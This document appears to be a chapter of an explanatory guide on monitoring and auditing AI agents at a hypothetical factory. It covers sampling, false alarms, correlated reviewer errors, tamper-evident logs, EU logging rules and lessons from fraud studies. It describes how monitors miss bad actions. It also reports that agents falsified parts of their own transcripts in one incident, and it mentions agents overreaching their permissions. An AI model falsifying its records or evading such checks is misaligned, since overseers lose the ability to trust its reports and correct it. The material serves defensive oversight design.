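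The usual remedy is to keep some of the checks random. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) proposes a scheme in which every answer that a first AI reviewer passes still has a fixed chance of going to a second judge, so that any kind of error could be exposed. The chance of exposure can be tiny, though. If the manager spends 50 of the 300 checks on the other 98,000 actions, the chance of finding one of the two bad ones is about one in 1,000 each month. The random checks are more useful for showing whether the firm has badly misjudged which actions are risky. If 5 per cent of the supposedly safe actions were unsanctioned, the 50 checks would find at least one of them 92 per cent of the time.

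Ordinary checks of unflagged cases helped in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food-assistance payments. When the AI flagged only 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions met the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 25 met it if staff also reviewed some unflagged ones. But payment errors are far more common than one in 10,000, so this is weak evidence about very rare actions.

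### The false-alarm problem

Software can check all 100,000 actions, which removes the sampling problem, but its false alerts can far outnumber the true ones. If an alarm catches 90 per cent of unsanctioned actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, a month with 10 unsanctioned actions produces 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones (1 per cent of 99,990). At five minutes each, the alerts take 84 hours to review, about half of one person's working month, and fewer than one in a hundred is real.

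The general formula is:

share of alerts that are true = (p × catch rate) ÷ (p × catch rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

When p is very small, an alarm's usefulness depends mostly on its false-alarm rate. Raising the plant's catch rate from 90 to 100 per cent would add one true alert, while halving the false-alarm rate would save about 42 hours. For half of the alerts to be true, the alarm could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless actions.

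*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for intruders. Axelsson assumed a small network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each of which left ten records. Even a detector that missed nothing would have to wrongly flag no more than one record in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be true. At 100 false alarms a day, at most 2 per cent would be true, and Axelsson expected that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. His figures were assumptions too, but the conclusion holds for any similarly rare event.

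An alarm's test score can therefore mislead a buyer. If half of the test cases were bad, the plant's alarm would be right in 99 per cent of its alerts, but at the plant it is right in fewer than 1 per cent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that test designers set the share of bad cases far above anything in real use. It adds that in practice the time available for review determines how sensitive an alarm can be. If finance can spare 20 hours a month, it can read 240 alerts. The false-alarm rate then has to fall to about 0.23 per cent, and a stricter alarm will usually miss more bad actions. Some alarms can't be made strict enough. If an alarm gives its highest suspicion score to 0.5 per cent of harmless actions, any setting that flags anything will flag at least 500 harmless actions.

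The figure of 84 hours may be too high, because false alarms tend to come in groups. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a monitor for agents that leak information and found that 24 per cent of the calls it flagged were real leaks. Flags appeared in 59 per cent of sessions, rather than the 69 per cent expected if each flag had been independent. If a single stocktake set off 200 of the plant's alerts, someone could dismiss them together.

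Whether false alarms are worth accepting depends on how much harm a miss does. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) examined AI systems that check other AI systems' work. Giving the checkers a detailed account of how the work was done cut their misses from 1.4 per cent to zero, but raised false alarms from 39 per cent to 60 per cent. In a batch where half the work is flawed, that change is worthwhile if a miss does at least about 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. At the plant's rate of one in 10,000, a miss would have to do about 150,000 times as much harm.

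### Checks that fail together

Several imperfect checks can combine into a good one, but only if they miss different actions. If three checks each catch half of all unsanctioned actions and their misses are independent, an action escapes all three with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent, so together they catch 87.5 per cent. If all three miss the same actions, together they still catch only half.

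In most real cases, the checks' blind spots partly overlap. Suppose 40 per cent of bad actions are invisible to all three checks because all three rely on the agent's own forecast, and each check independently catches five sixths of the rest. Each check then catches half of all bad actions, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the overlap. Together they catch just under 60 per cent, and a fourth check of the same kind would barely help.

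People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had students at two universities write 27 programs to the same specification without discussing it. The programs were very reliable, and six passed all one million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. Some programmers had made the same errors in geometry.

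AI reviewers have a similar problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Kohli estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above 2.6. The panel did no better than its best member on two of the three sets of sentences, and its advantage on the third was within the noise.

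Panels of AI judges can still help when their errors overlap. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 AI judges in a project on product data for online shops. Together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel still did better than any one judge alone. Errors overlapped more between judges from the same model family than between families. The method of checking matters as well as the model. *Theoria* (2026) compared three ways of verifying written reasoning. At least one method went wrong on 15 problems, but all three went wrong on only two of them.

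A second check can add little even when it often disagrees with the first. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) used two AI scanners to find test runs in which an agent had access to the answers. One scanner caught 70 per cent of these runs and the other caught 42 per cent. If their misses had been unrelated, together they would have caught 83 per cent, but they caught 75. The sample was small enough that the true figure could be from 63 to 88 per cent, a range that includes 83, so the result is weak evidence that the scanners tend to miss the same runs.

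Comparing the checkers with each other does not solve this. Disagreement between them is a useful warning, but *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that models that consistently make the same error do not contradict each other.

### Which numbers a firm can measure

The plant can get the number of actions from its log and time how long each alert takes to review. It can measure the false-alarm rate by counting how many harmless actions the alarm flags. For the catch rate, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends inserting known errors into the work that people review and counting how many they find. If the plant ran the same errors through all its checks, it would also learn how often different checks miss the same ones. However, people can insert only the kinds of error they have thought of.

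The share of actions that are unsanctioned is the hardest number to get, because the firm sees only the ones it catches. A random sample can put an upper limit on it. If a reviewer who recognises 70 per cent of bad actions checks 300 actions and finds no bad ones, the limit is about 1.4 per cent, which is of little use when the true share might be 0.01 per cent. The firm doesn't need to know how often the agent misbehaves to work out how much it stands to lose before anyone notices.

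### Speed multiplied by delay

For an action that the agent repeats, the damage is roughly:

harm = harm per action × actions per hour × hours of detection delay

Monthly reconciliation suited people because people work slowly. If a clerk starts making 20 wrong payments a day just after one reconciliation, there will be about 440 by the next. A system that makes one wrong payment every second would make 2.6 million in the same 30 days. Daily reconciliation would greatly reduce that number, but the firm would still have 86,400 wrong payments.

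Errors in ordinary trading software can cause large losses within minutes. In August 2012 a faulty order system at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The SEC (2013), the US markets regulator, found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, and that nobody had acted on them. It also found that Knight lacked adequate controls at the last point before orders left the firm, such as comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. A check made after the orders went out would have had to work within seconds to keep the loss small, whereas that comparison could have stopped the surplus orders before they reached the market.

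The plant can use the formula to choose between checks. Suppose its agent can make one payment a minute of up to £2,000, and a bookkeeper reconciles the bank account weekly. The plant could lose up to about £20 million in a week, so weekly reconciliation is no protection on its own. If the bank refuses to pay out more than £5,000 a day, the plant could lose at most £35,000 a week. The cap is a preventive check that takes no one's time, and it works however rare the misbehaviour is.

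Some actions need a check beforehand even if the agent takes them only once, because the firm could not undo the harm. Examples are paying a new bank account, deleting stock records and changing a machine's safety settings. Reid and colleagues would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and send people the irreversible, high-impact or unfamiliar ones. If 200 of the plant's 100,000 actions a month need a person's approval, approving them takes about 17 hours. A reordered machine schedule can wait for the weekly sample, since the worst result is some overtime.

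Changes to the agent's own permissions, or to what the log records, also belong with the 200. They may do no direct harm, but they can delay detection of everything the agent does afterwards.

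## What an audit trail records and when it can be trusted

The head of finance asks in April why the plant bought 14 tonnes of wire in March. The invoice gives the weight and the price, but it doesn't show whether the agent misread a forecast, exceeded its authority or followed somebody's instruction. For that, finance needs a record of how the order came about.

### What a useful entry contains

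*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how firms control what agents may do. It argues that each time an agent uses a tool, the firm should be able to establish whose authority the agent is exercising, for what task, through which chain of delegation, on which system and within what limits. An auditor also needs to know the time, the information the agent had, the result and any decision a person made. The table shows two entries for the same wire order.

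| Field | Poor entry | Useful entry |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 March | 3 March, 09:14:22 |
| Who acted | Purchasing | Wire-ordering agent, version 12, on its own account |
| Who delegated the task | (blank) | Purchasing manager, standing instruction of 1 March |
| Authority | (blank) | Approval 317, for up to 14 tonnes |
| Input seen | (blank) | The agent's forecast 88 (13.7 million clips) |
| Action | Ordered wire | Sent purchase order 5521 for 14 tonnes at £1,000 a tonne |
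| Result | OK | Supplier confirmed at 09:16 |
| Human decision | Approved | Purchasing manager approved at 08:50, having opened forecast 88 only |

Both entries are true, but only the useful one shows that the agent stayed within the approved quantity and that the agent and the manager relied on the same forecast. The auditor should next compare that forecast with the order book. With the poor entry, the auditor would have to ask the purchasing staff what they remember. The version number matters because an update to the underlying AI model can change how an agent responds to the same instruction.

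Refused requests belong in the log too. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for banks' security teams that logs every refusal with the rule the request broke. If the plant's agent tried to open the payroll files three times in a morning and was refused each time, it would have done no harm, but somebody should ask why it tried. The system stores references to sensitive documents instead of copies, so that the log does not become another place payroll data can leak from. Fatouros and colleagues have not tested the design in production.

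### Where the trail breaks

If three buyers and the agent share an account called "purchasing", the log can't show which of them placed an order. Shared accounts seem to be common. The Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026) reports the not-for-profit association's survey of 228 IT and security professionals. 43 per cent said their organisations used shared service accounts for agents, and 31 per cent said their organisations let agents work under human identities. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

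A trail can break between systems even when every account has one owner. The plant's order is number 5521 in the purchasing system, but the bank has its own reference for the payment and the agent's software has another for the job. Without a common number, an auditor has to match the records by date and amount, which fails if two payments of £14,000 left on the same day. A purchasing system clock that runs half an hour slow can make the order appear to come before its approval. The trail also has a gap when one agent passes work to a second and the log records only the second. Surapani and colleagues found few documented deployments in which a firm could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep them within what that person had delegated and let the person contest them afterwards.

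The worst break in an audit trail comes from an agent that nobody has registered. For example, a sales clerk might build a small agent to chase late payments, run it under their own login and then leave the firm. The agent would keep writing to customers, but the IT department wouldn't have it on its list of systems and would have nobody to ask about it.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) ran a second survey in January 2026, with 418 responses from IT and security professionals. In the previous year, 82 per cent had discovered AI agents they had not known about, and 41 per cent had done so more than once. Yet 68 per cent reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. If all 418 answered both questions, at least half reported high confidence and had also discovered unknown agents.

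A team that has just found and registered a stray agent has some reason to feel better informed, so this need not be the contradiction the Alliance takes it to be. The 41 per cent who were surprised repeatedly have less reason to feel that way.

The 82 per cent figure is good evidence that many security teams have found unknown agents, but it can't establish the share of all firms with unregistered agents or the number of such agents in a typical firm. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about four percentage points, but this was an online survey, and people who had already had trouble with agents may have been more willing to answer. Token Security, whose product finds unknown agents, financed the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The figure also counts discoveries, so an organisation that never looked would have nothing to report.

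Old agents may be a large part of the problem. *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), a Cloud Security Alliance survey report, found that only 21 per cent of organisations had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19 per cent were highly confident that they retired them fully. The plant could look for leftover agents by comparing its register of agents with the accounts that logged in last month and with its bills from AI providers. Finance may know about an agent before IT does because it handles those bills.

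### Append-only storage and hash chains

A complete log is of little use if somebody can rewrite it. Append-only storage lets users add entries but not change or delete old ones. If a storekeeper types the wrong weight, they add a second entry to correct it, and both stay in the log. Append-only storage is a preventive check against tampering. Hash chaining is a detective check, because it reveals whether anyone has changed an old entry.

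A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function even a tiny change gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on both the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

A toy version calculates each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 31, adding the number in the new entry, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The first entry uses zero as the previous fingerprint.

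| Entry | Number recorded | Calculation | Fingerprint (remainder after dividing by 97) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wire ordered, tonnes | 14 | 0 × 31 + 14 = 14 | 14 |
| 2. Wire delivered, tonnes | 14 | 14 × 31 + 14 = 448 | 60 |
| 3. Payment, pounds | 14,000 | 60 × 31 + 14,000 = 15,860 | 49 |

Now somebody changes the first entry to 10 tonnes to make the surplus look like the supplier's mistake. The fingerprint of entry 1 should then be 10, but the log still shows 14. If they replace the 14 with 10, entry 2 no longer matches, because its fingerprint should now be 33 instead of 60. If they correct that too, the fingerprint of entry 3 should be 85 instead of 49.

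A person who controlled the entire log could recalculate all three fingerprints, so the firm has to keep the latest one somewhere else. If the head of finance wrote down 49 on the day of the payment and the log now gives 85, the log has changed since then.

The toy rule is too weak for real use because an order for 111 tonnes would have the same fingerprint as an order for 14. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which cryptographers designed so that nobody could find two texts with the same fingerprint in a practical amount of time.

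If the chain still matches the saved fingerprint, nobody has altered, removed or inserted an entry in that part of the log since the head of finance saved it. A match doesn't show that the entries were true when they were written. If only 10 tonnes arrived and the storekeeper typed 14, the chain will still match. It also can't reveal an action that nobody logged. Entries are protected only once someone saves the fingerprint, so a firm that saves it once a month leaves up to a month of entries open to change. Software can save it every minute at almost no cost.

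### Who should keep the record

Even an honest agent that writes its own log may leave out a step it considers unimportant, or record an order it meant to send as one it sent. Fatouros and colleagues therefore give the log to the software that runs the agents, and the specialist agents own no part of it. At the plant, the purchasing system could write the entry as the order passes through it. The agent's explanation of why it ordered the wire is still worth keeping, as long as the log labels it as the agent's account.

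AI agents have already falsified records that they wrote themselves. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the research organisation METR reports that agents in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale.

The rule also applies to people. A production manager whose bonus depends on output should not be able to edit the log of machine hours. An outside recorder captures only what passes through it, so if the agent can reach the supplier by email as well as through the purchasing system, somebody has to log the email too.

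### When people trust a faulty record

A record can come from an independent system and still be wrong. In 1999, Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, generally had to cover any shortfall in their accounts. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money and often prosecuted. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions the Post Office brought itself.

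Many of the shortfalls did not exist. At the Dalmellington branch in Scotland in 2015, Horizon recorded one £8,000 cash transfer four times, creating a false shortfall of £24,000. In December 2019 the High Court found that faults in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. An entry in a branch's accounts therefore did not prove that anyone in the branch had made it.

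To detect tampering, Fujitsu calculated a checksum, a simple kind of fingerprint, for each audit file when it archived the file and again when someone retrieved it. A match showed that the file had not changed in the archive, but not that Horizon had counted the money correctly.

The Post Office could have checked the figures against other evidence. Fujitsu held detailed records of what happened at each counter, but investigators often did not request them, and the subpostmasters could not get them without help. Hundreds of people in unconnected branches reported shortfalls they could not explain, which should have raised doubts about the software. Many subpostmasters recall helpline staff telling them that nobody else had the problem. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, which put the burden on the people least able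 to examine it. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, after finding that the Post Office had failed to properly investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed hundreds more in 2024.

Firms that adopt agents could repeat this mistake. If the plant's log shows that a machine operator changed the wire setting at 3 a.m. and the operator denies it, the manager has two conflicting pieces of evidence. A third source from outside the system, such as the door-entry log or a colleague on the same shift, may resolve the conflict. The operator should also see the log before anyone decides, since the operator may be the only person who knows that the machine restarted itself that night.

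### A log that nobody reads

Even an accurate log helps detect a problem only if a person reads it, or if software reads it and alerts a person. Otherwise it is useful only for reconstructing events after someone has discovered the problem in another way. At Knight Capital, the 97 emails about an error helped investigators afterwards but did not prevent the loss. In the Alliance's survey of 418 professionals, 24 per cent said their organisation required a log entry when an agent exceeded its scope. Another 38 per cent said it required human approval, and 11 per cent said it blocked the action automatically. Monitoring was mostly periodic (59 per cent), so an entry could go unread for some time.

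A US regulation of 1997, 21 CFR Part 11, requires drug manufacturers to keep audit trails with automatic time stamps for their electronic records. The trail has to show when somebody created, changed or deleted a record, and a change may not hide the earlier value. Suppose a chemist measures a batch of tablets at 94 per cent of the stated dose, below the limit of 95, and then changes the result to 96. The final report would show a pass, but the trail would show both values, the time of the change and the chemist's name.

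The trail is useful only if someone reviews it before the tablets ship. In 2018 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which enforces the regulation, recommended that whoever reviews a record also review changes to its critical data before approving it. The FDA also rejected shared logins, because they don't identify a person, and recommended that system administrators be independent of the people responsible for the records' content.

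The European equivalent is Annex 11 of the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice, which dates from 2011. Under the annex, manufacturers should consider audit trails according to risk, document the reason for any change and review the trails regularly. A review could count as regular even if it took place after the medicine had reached patients.

In July 2025, the EU published a draft revision of parts of its good manufacturing practice (GMP) guide for medicines. *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4*, from PIC/S, an international body of medicines inspectors, describes the draft as strengthening controls on audit trails and data integrity. *EU GMP Annex 11 22 digital compliance in life sciences*, from the testing company Qualitest, interprets the draft as making audit-trail review part of daily work. The drafting group sorted about 2,900 comments before starting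 its detailed review, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead*. The target for completion is the fourth quarter of 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *EMA new plans for the EU GMP Guide*.

The plant could likewise tie the review to a decision that has to wait for it. If finance reads the trail for each wire order before releasing the payment, a forgotten review will soon be noticed, because the unpaid supplier will call. For the agent's other actions, software could alert finance to changed quantities and to any gap in the log.

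The precedent suggests that such a rule is practical, but firms do not always follow it. FDA inspectors have repeatedly found laboratories with shared logins, deleted test results and disabled audit trails.

### What EU law will require

The EU's AI Act requires logs for high-risk AI systems, a category that covers certain sensitive uses, such as hiring, and some safety parts of products. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor operation. *Article 19* requires providers, the firms that supply the systems, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems, and also requires them to monitor the systems and assign competent people to oversee them.

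None of these duties applies yet. Most of the Act's rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those for high-risk systems. The three articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems intended for public authorities comply.

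The duties would probably not apply to the paperclip plant. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies an agent that processes invoices and triggers payments as high-risk only if it also assesses creditworthiness. Scheduling machines is unlikely to make the agent high-risk either, because the amended law excludes software used only to optimise performance, automate work or check quality where safety is not at stake. The agent could become high-risk if it began assigning shifts based on each operator's past performance, since the Act lists that kind of worker management as high-risk.

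For firms that do fall under the Act, Article 12 prescribes specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Technical standards are supposed to fill in the rest, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls would not be enough. It attributes many serious failures to confusion about who delegated what and whether anyone exercised oversight. In the wire order example, the poor entry left the fields for delegation and oversight blank or filled them with one word.

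Six months may also be too short. The technology company in PwC's example overpaid commissions for nine months before an internal audit found the error. If it had deleted its logs after six months, the auditors would have had no trail for the first three. A firm should keep its logs for longer than the gap between its least frequent checks, which means well over a year for a plant with an annual audit.

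## What human fraud cases show about which checks work

Nobody has collected enough cases of AI agents acting without authority to say which checks find them. Lemieux and Abouzeid's study covers 18 incidents. Employee fraud is far better documented, because it costs firms money and many pay investigators to find out what happened. A dishonest purchasing employee is also in much the same position as a misbehaving agent, since both have legitimate access to the firm's systems.

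The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, has gathered more than 24,000 cases since 1996. Its latest study, *Occupational Fraud 2026*, covers 2,402 cases in 143 countries, with a median loss of $104,000. The cases include stolen stock, false invoices and bribes from suppliers. In every case, someone deliberately misused their employer's resources to enrich themselves, so the cases are a better guide to an agent's concealed actions than to honest mistakes.

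### How the frauds came to light

| What first revealed the fraud | Share of cases | Median months until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Tip | 43% | 12 |
| Internal audit | 15% | 12 |
| Management review | 13% | 12 |
| Document examination | 5% | 12 |
| Account reconciliation | 5% | 8 |
| Accident | 4% | 12 |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% | 7 |
| Surveillance | 2% | 6 |
| External audit | 2% | 18 |
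| Notification by the police | 2% | 24 |
| Confession | 1% | 14 |
| Other | 5% | not given |

Tips revealed almost three times as many frauds as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees gave 55 per cent of the tips, customers 21 per cent and vendors 11 per cent. Examining documents and reconciling accounts, the closest equivalents to the paperclip plant's three-way match and bank reconciliation, together revealed only a tenth of the cases.

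One likely reason is that some frauds leave no discrepancies in the paperwork. If a wire supplier bribes the plant's buyer to accept a high price, the order, delivery and invoice all match. But a rival supplier who lost the contract despite offering a lower price may suspect something. In cases where the main culprit worked in purchasing, 83 per cent involved corruption, a category that includes bribery and conflicts of interest.

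Tips also matter in frauds where companies mislead their investors. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied all reported cases at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. According to a 2007 working-paper version, employees revealed 19 per cent of the frauds, industry regulators 16 per cent, auditors 14 per cent, the media 14 per cent and the SEC 6 per cent. People with an explicit duty to look for fraud found only 35 per cent before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on company accounts, and slightly more than half afterwards. Employees mattered less than in ACFE's cases, but they still found more frauds than auditors did.

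Tips are slow, however. In ACFE's study, frauds revealed by a tip lasted a median of 12 months, the same as those revealed by an internal audit. Frauds found through surveillance, automated monitoring or reconciliation lasted a median of six to eight months. Part of that difference must come from the kind of fraud each method can find. A reconciliation may reveal a missing payment within weeks, but it will never reveal a bribe. A fraud that survives eight monthly reconciliations will probably survive the ninth, and if a colleague finally reports it, the whole delay is included in the figure for tips.

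Frauds that lasted longer caused larger losses. ACFE puts the typical loss at $9,400 for each month a fraud continued. A third of frauds ended within six months, and their median loss was $40,000. The 5 per cent that lasted more than five years had a median loss of more than $1.1 million.

### False documents, missing checks and accomplices

Only 11 per cent of the frauds involved no concealment. In 39 per cent of cases the culprits created false paper documents, and in 28 per cent false electronic ones. In 7 per cent they forced or altered an account reconciliation, so the check wrongly indicated that the accounts were in order.

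Still, many of the culprits had few controls to get around. Investigators named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in 33 per cent of cases, an override of existing controls in 19 per cent, and a lack of management review in 18 per cent. In an override, somebody gets round a check, for example by telling the accounts clerk to pay now and find the receiving note later. A firm worried about its agent should therefore make sure that its ordinary checks exist, and that people carry them out, before it buys anything more sophisticated.

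Losses rose with the culprit's authority. Frauds by ordinary employees had a median loss of $50,000 and lasted 8 months. The figures were $125,000 and 14 months for managers, and $475,000 and 23 months for owners and executives. An AI agent that can approve orders and release payments has a manager's access, even if the firm considers its role clerical.

Nearly half of the frauds involved more than one person. The median loss was $55,000 with one perpetrator, $125,000 with two and $324,000 with three or more. The median duration was 12 months for all three groups, so the larger groups took money faster. Groups of three or more took about $27,000 a month, compared with $4,600 for a person acting alone. ACFE suggests that accomplices are better able to get past controls, which makes sense because segregation of duties depends on the buyer and the storekeeper not cooperating.

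### Why the figures need care

The study is a survey in which fraud examiners each described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. A case counted only if the investigation was complete and the examiner was reasonably sure who had committed the fraud. ACFE could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. The sample therefore leaves out most small frauds, all unsolved ones and every fraud that nobody noticed. Tips revealed 43 per cent of the cases in the sample, but this does not mean that a new fraud has a 43 per cent chance of prompting a tip.

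The same problem affects the low figure for automated monitoring. About half of the firms monitored their data proactively, yet automated monitoring first revealed only 3 per cent of the frauds. The software may miss most frauds, or it may catch many while they are small, and those would rarely be the largest case an examiner had seen that year.

It is even harder to tell whether a particular check reduces losses. Firms that carried out surprise audits had a median loss of $74,000 and found the fraud after 8 months, compared with $149,000 and 16 months at firms that did not. Management review and proactive data monitoring had similar advantages. But firms with a code of conduct also had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $200,000 at firms without one, and a document that most employees read once is unlikely to halve theft. The 12 per cent of firms without a code are probably badly run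 in other ways too, and general bad management may also explain part of the apparent benefit of surprise audits. A surprise audit does have an obvious way to work, since it gives the culprit no time to tidy the records, so the plant has good reason to try one, though not to expect it to halve losses.

One of ACFE's claims about tips does not follow from its numbers. It says that employees with fraud training from their firms were more than twice as likely to submit a tip that exposed a fraud, because 71 per cent of the employees who gave tips had such training and 29 per cent did not. But 67 per cent of the firms in the study trained their employees, so roughly 67 per cent of the tips would have come from trained staff even if training had made no difference.

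### Estimating the frauds that nobody finds

Surveys of investigators cannot count undetected frauds, but the collapses of Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, made an estimate possible for one type. Enron, an energy company, collapsed in an accounting scandal in late 2001, and Andersen soon followed. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to search the books they were taking over. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also looking for the next Enron.

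Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used this as a natural experiment. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large American companies, and counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. In either group, the share of companies caught equals the share committing fraud multiplied by the chance of being caught. If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it at Andersen's former clients, then:

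normal chance of detection = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

For example, if 2 per cent of the other companies and 6 per cent of Andersen's former clients had been caught, the normal chance of detection would be one in three.

The actual ratio depended on the measure of misconduct. It was 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed, 0.34 for corrected accounts (excluding clerical errors), 0.47 for securities fraud in general and 0.52 for cases in which the SEC took action. The economists trusted the first two most, because new auditors were likely to find that kind of misconduct. Together they gave a ratio of 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, so about two thirds of the frauds normally stay hidden. About 3.4 per cent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing that by 0.33 gives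 an estimate of 10 per cent committing one in an average year.

Dyck and colleagues tested whether Andersen was a bad auditor with unusually dishonest clients, which would weaken their estimate. They found that its clients had looked no more fraudulent than other companies between 1998 and 2000. From 2004 to 2006, after the special attention had faded, investigators caught the two groups at statistically similar rates. The estimate also assumes that scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. That is surely too strong, but if some frauds stayed hidden, the normal chance of detection is even lower than a third. A more serious weakness is that one of the two preferred measures rests on few cases, since auditors exposed only 21 frauds in the whole sample. The frauds are also only alleged, because companies nearly always settle such cases before a verdict.

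The estimate concerns companies that misreport their results, and nobody has a comparable experiment for employees who steal from their employers. If the same proportion applied to ACFE's cases, tips would reveal about 14 per cent of all frauds, and documents and reconciliations, which revealed a tenth of detected cases, would reveal about 3 per cent of all frauds. These figures are only illustrative, but they are a reason not to treat a year with few detected frauds as proof that the checks are working.

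### Putting an AI agent in the employee's place

ACFE's investigators reported at least one behavioural warning sign in 84 per cent of culprits. The most common were living beyond their means (39 per cent) and financial difficulties (29 per cent). Neither would help the firm detect misconduct by the plant's agent, which has no personal finances. That matters less than the figures suggest, because the investigators were describing people they already believed to be guilty, and ACFE gives no comparable figures for honest employees, many of whom also have money troubles. Another warning sign, being unusually close to a supplier or customer, appeared in 17 per cent of cases and could apply to the agent. If the agent favoured one supplier, the same pattern would appear in the order book, where finance could measure it.

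Refusing to take holidays is another traditional warning sign of fraud, because a stand-in may discover what the absent employee was hiding. The median fraud lasted 8 months at firms with compulsory leave or job rotation, compared with 12 months elsewhere. The plant could apply the same check to the agent. For one month a year, the purchasing manager could order the wire without it, working from the sales team's order book. If 10.2 tonnes turned out to be enough and the agent had been ordering 14, the manager would have reason to investigate.

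Records are the firm's main advantage over an AI agent. An employee who buys for the firm can arrange a bribe over lunch and leave no trace in its files. An agent acts through software, so the firm can record every order, message and opened file, as long as the agent does not control the log. If an employee forges a paper receipt, an investigator may have to find the supplier's copy, but an independent log of an agent's actions would already contain the original request.

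The hypothetical payment system described earlier could send £2,000 a minute, so a faulty agent could lose more in five minutes than a typical human fraud does in a month. Someone would probably notice such a fast loss sooner, if only because the account would run out of money. But even surveillance, the fastest method in ACFE's table, took a median of six months to detect fraud, which is another reason to have a daily cap on payments.

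Human fraud cases involving accomplices are a less direct guide to AI agents. A dishonest buyer who needs the storekeeper's help has to ask for it, and the storekeeper may refuse or report the request. An AI agent that does both jobs has both people's access and doesn't need to persuade anyone. Giving the jobs to two agents may not help much, because AI models tend to make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges did.

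*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured this overlap by comparing forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors. That probably overstates how far the models share flaws, because when something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they work independently. The cause may not matter for the plant, though, since its forecasts would be wrong together either way.

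### Who gives the tip when a department is automated

Tips revealed 43 per cent of the frauds, and employees supplied 55 per cent of those tips, so employees' tips revealed about 24 per cent of all the cases. If the plant replaces its buyers and accounts clerks with agents, it loses the people who sat near the work, overheard telephone calls and wondered about strange invoices. Other checks might find some of the same problems, but probably later.

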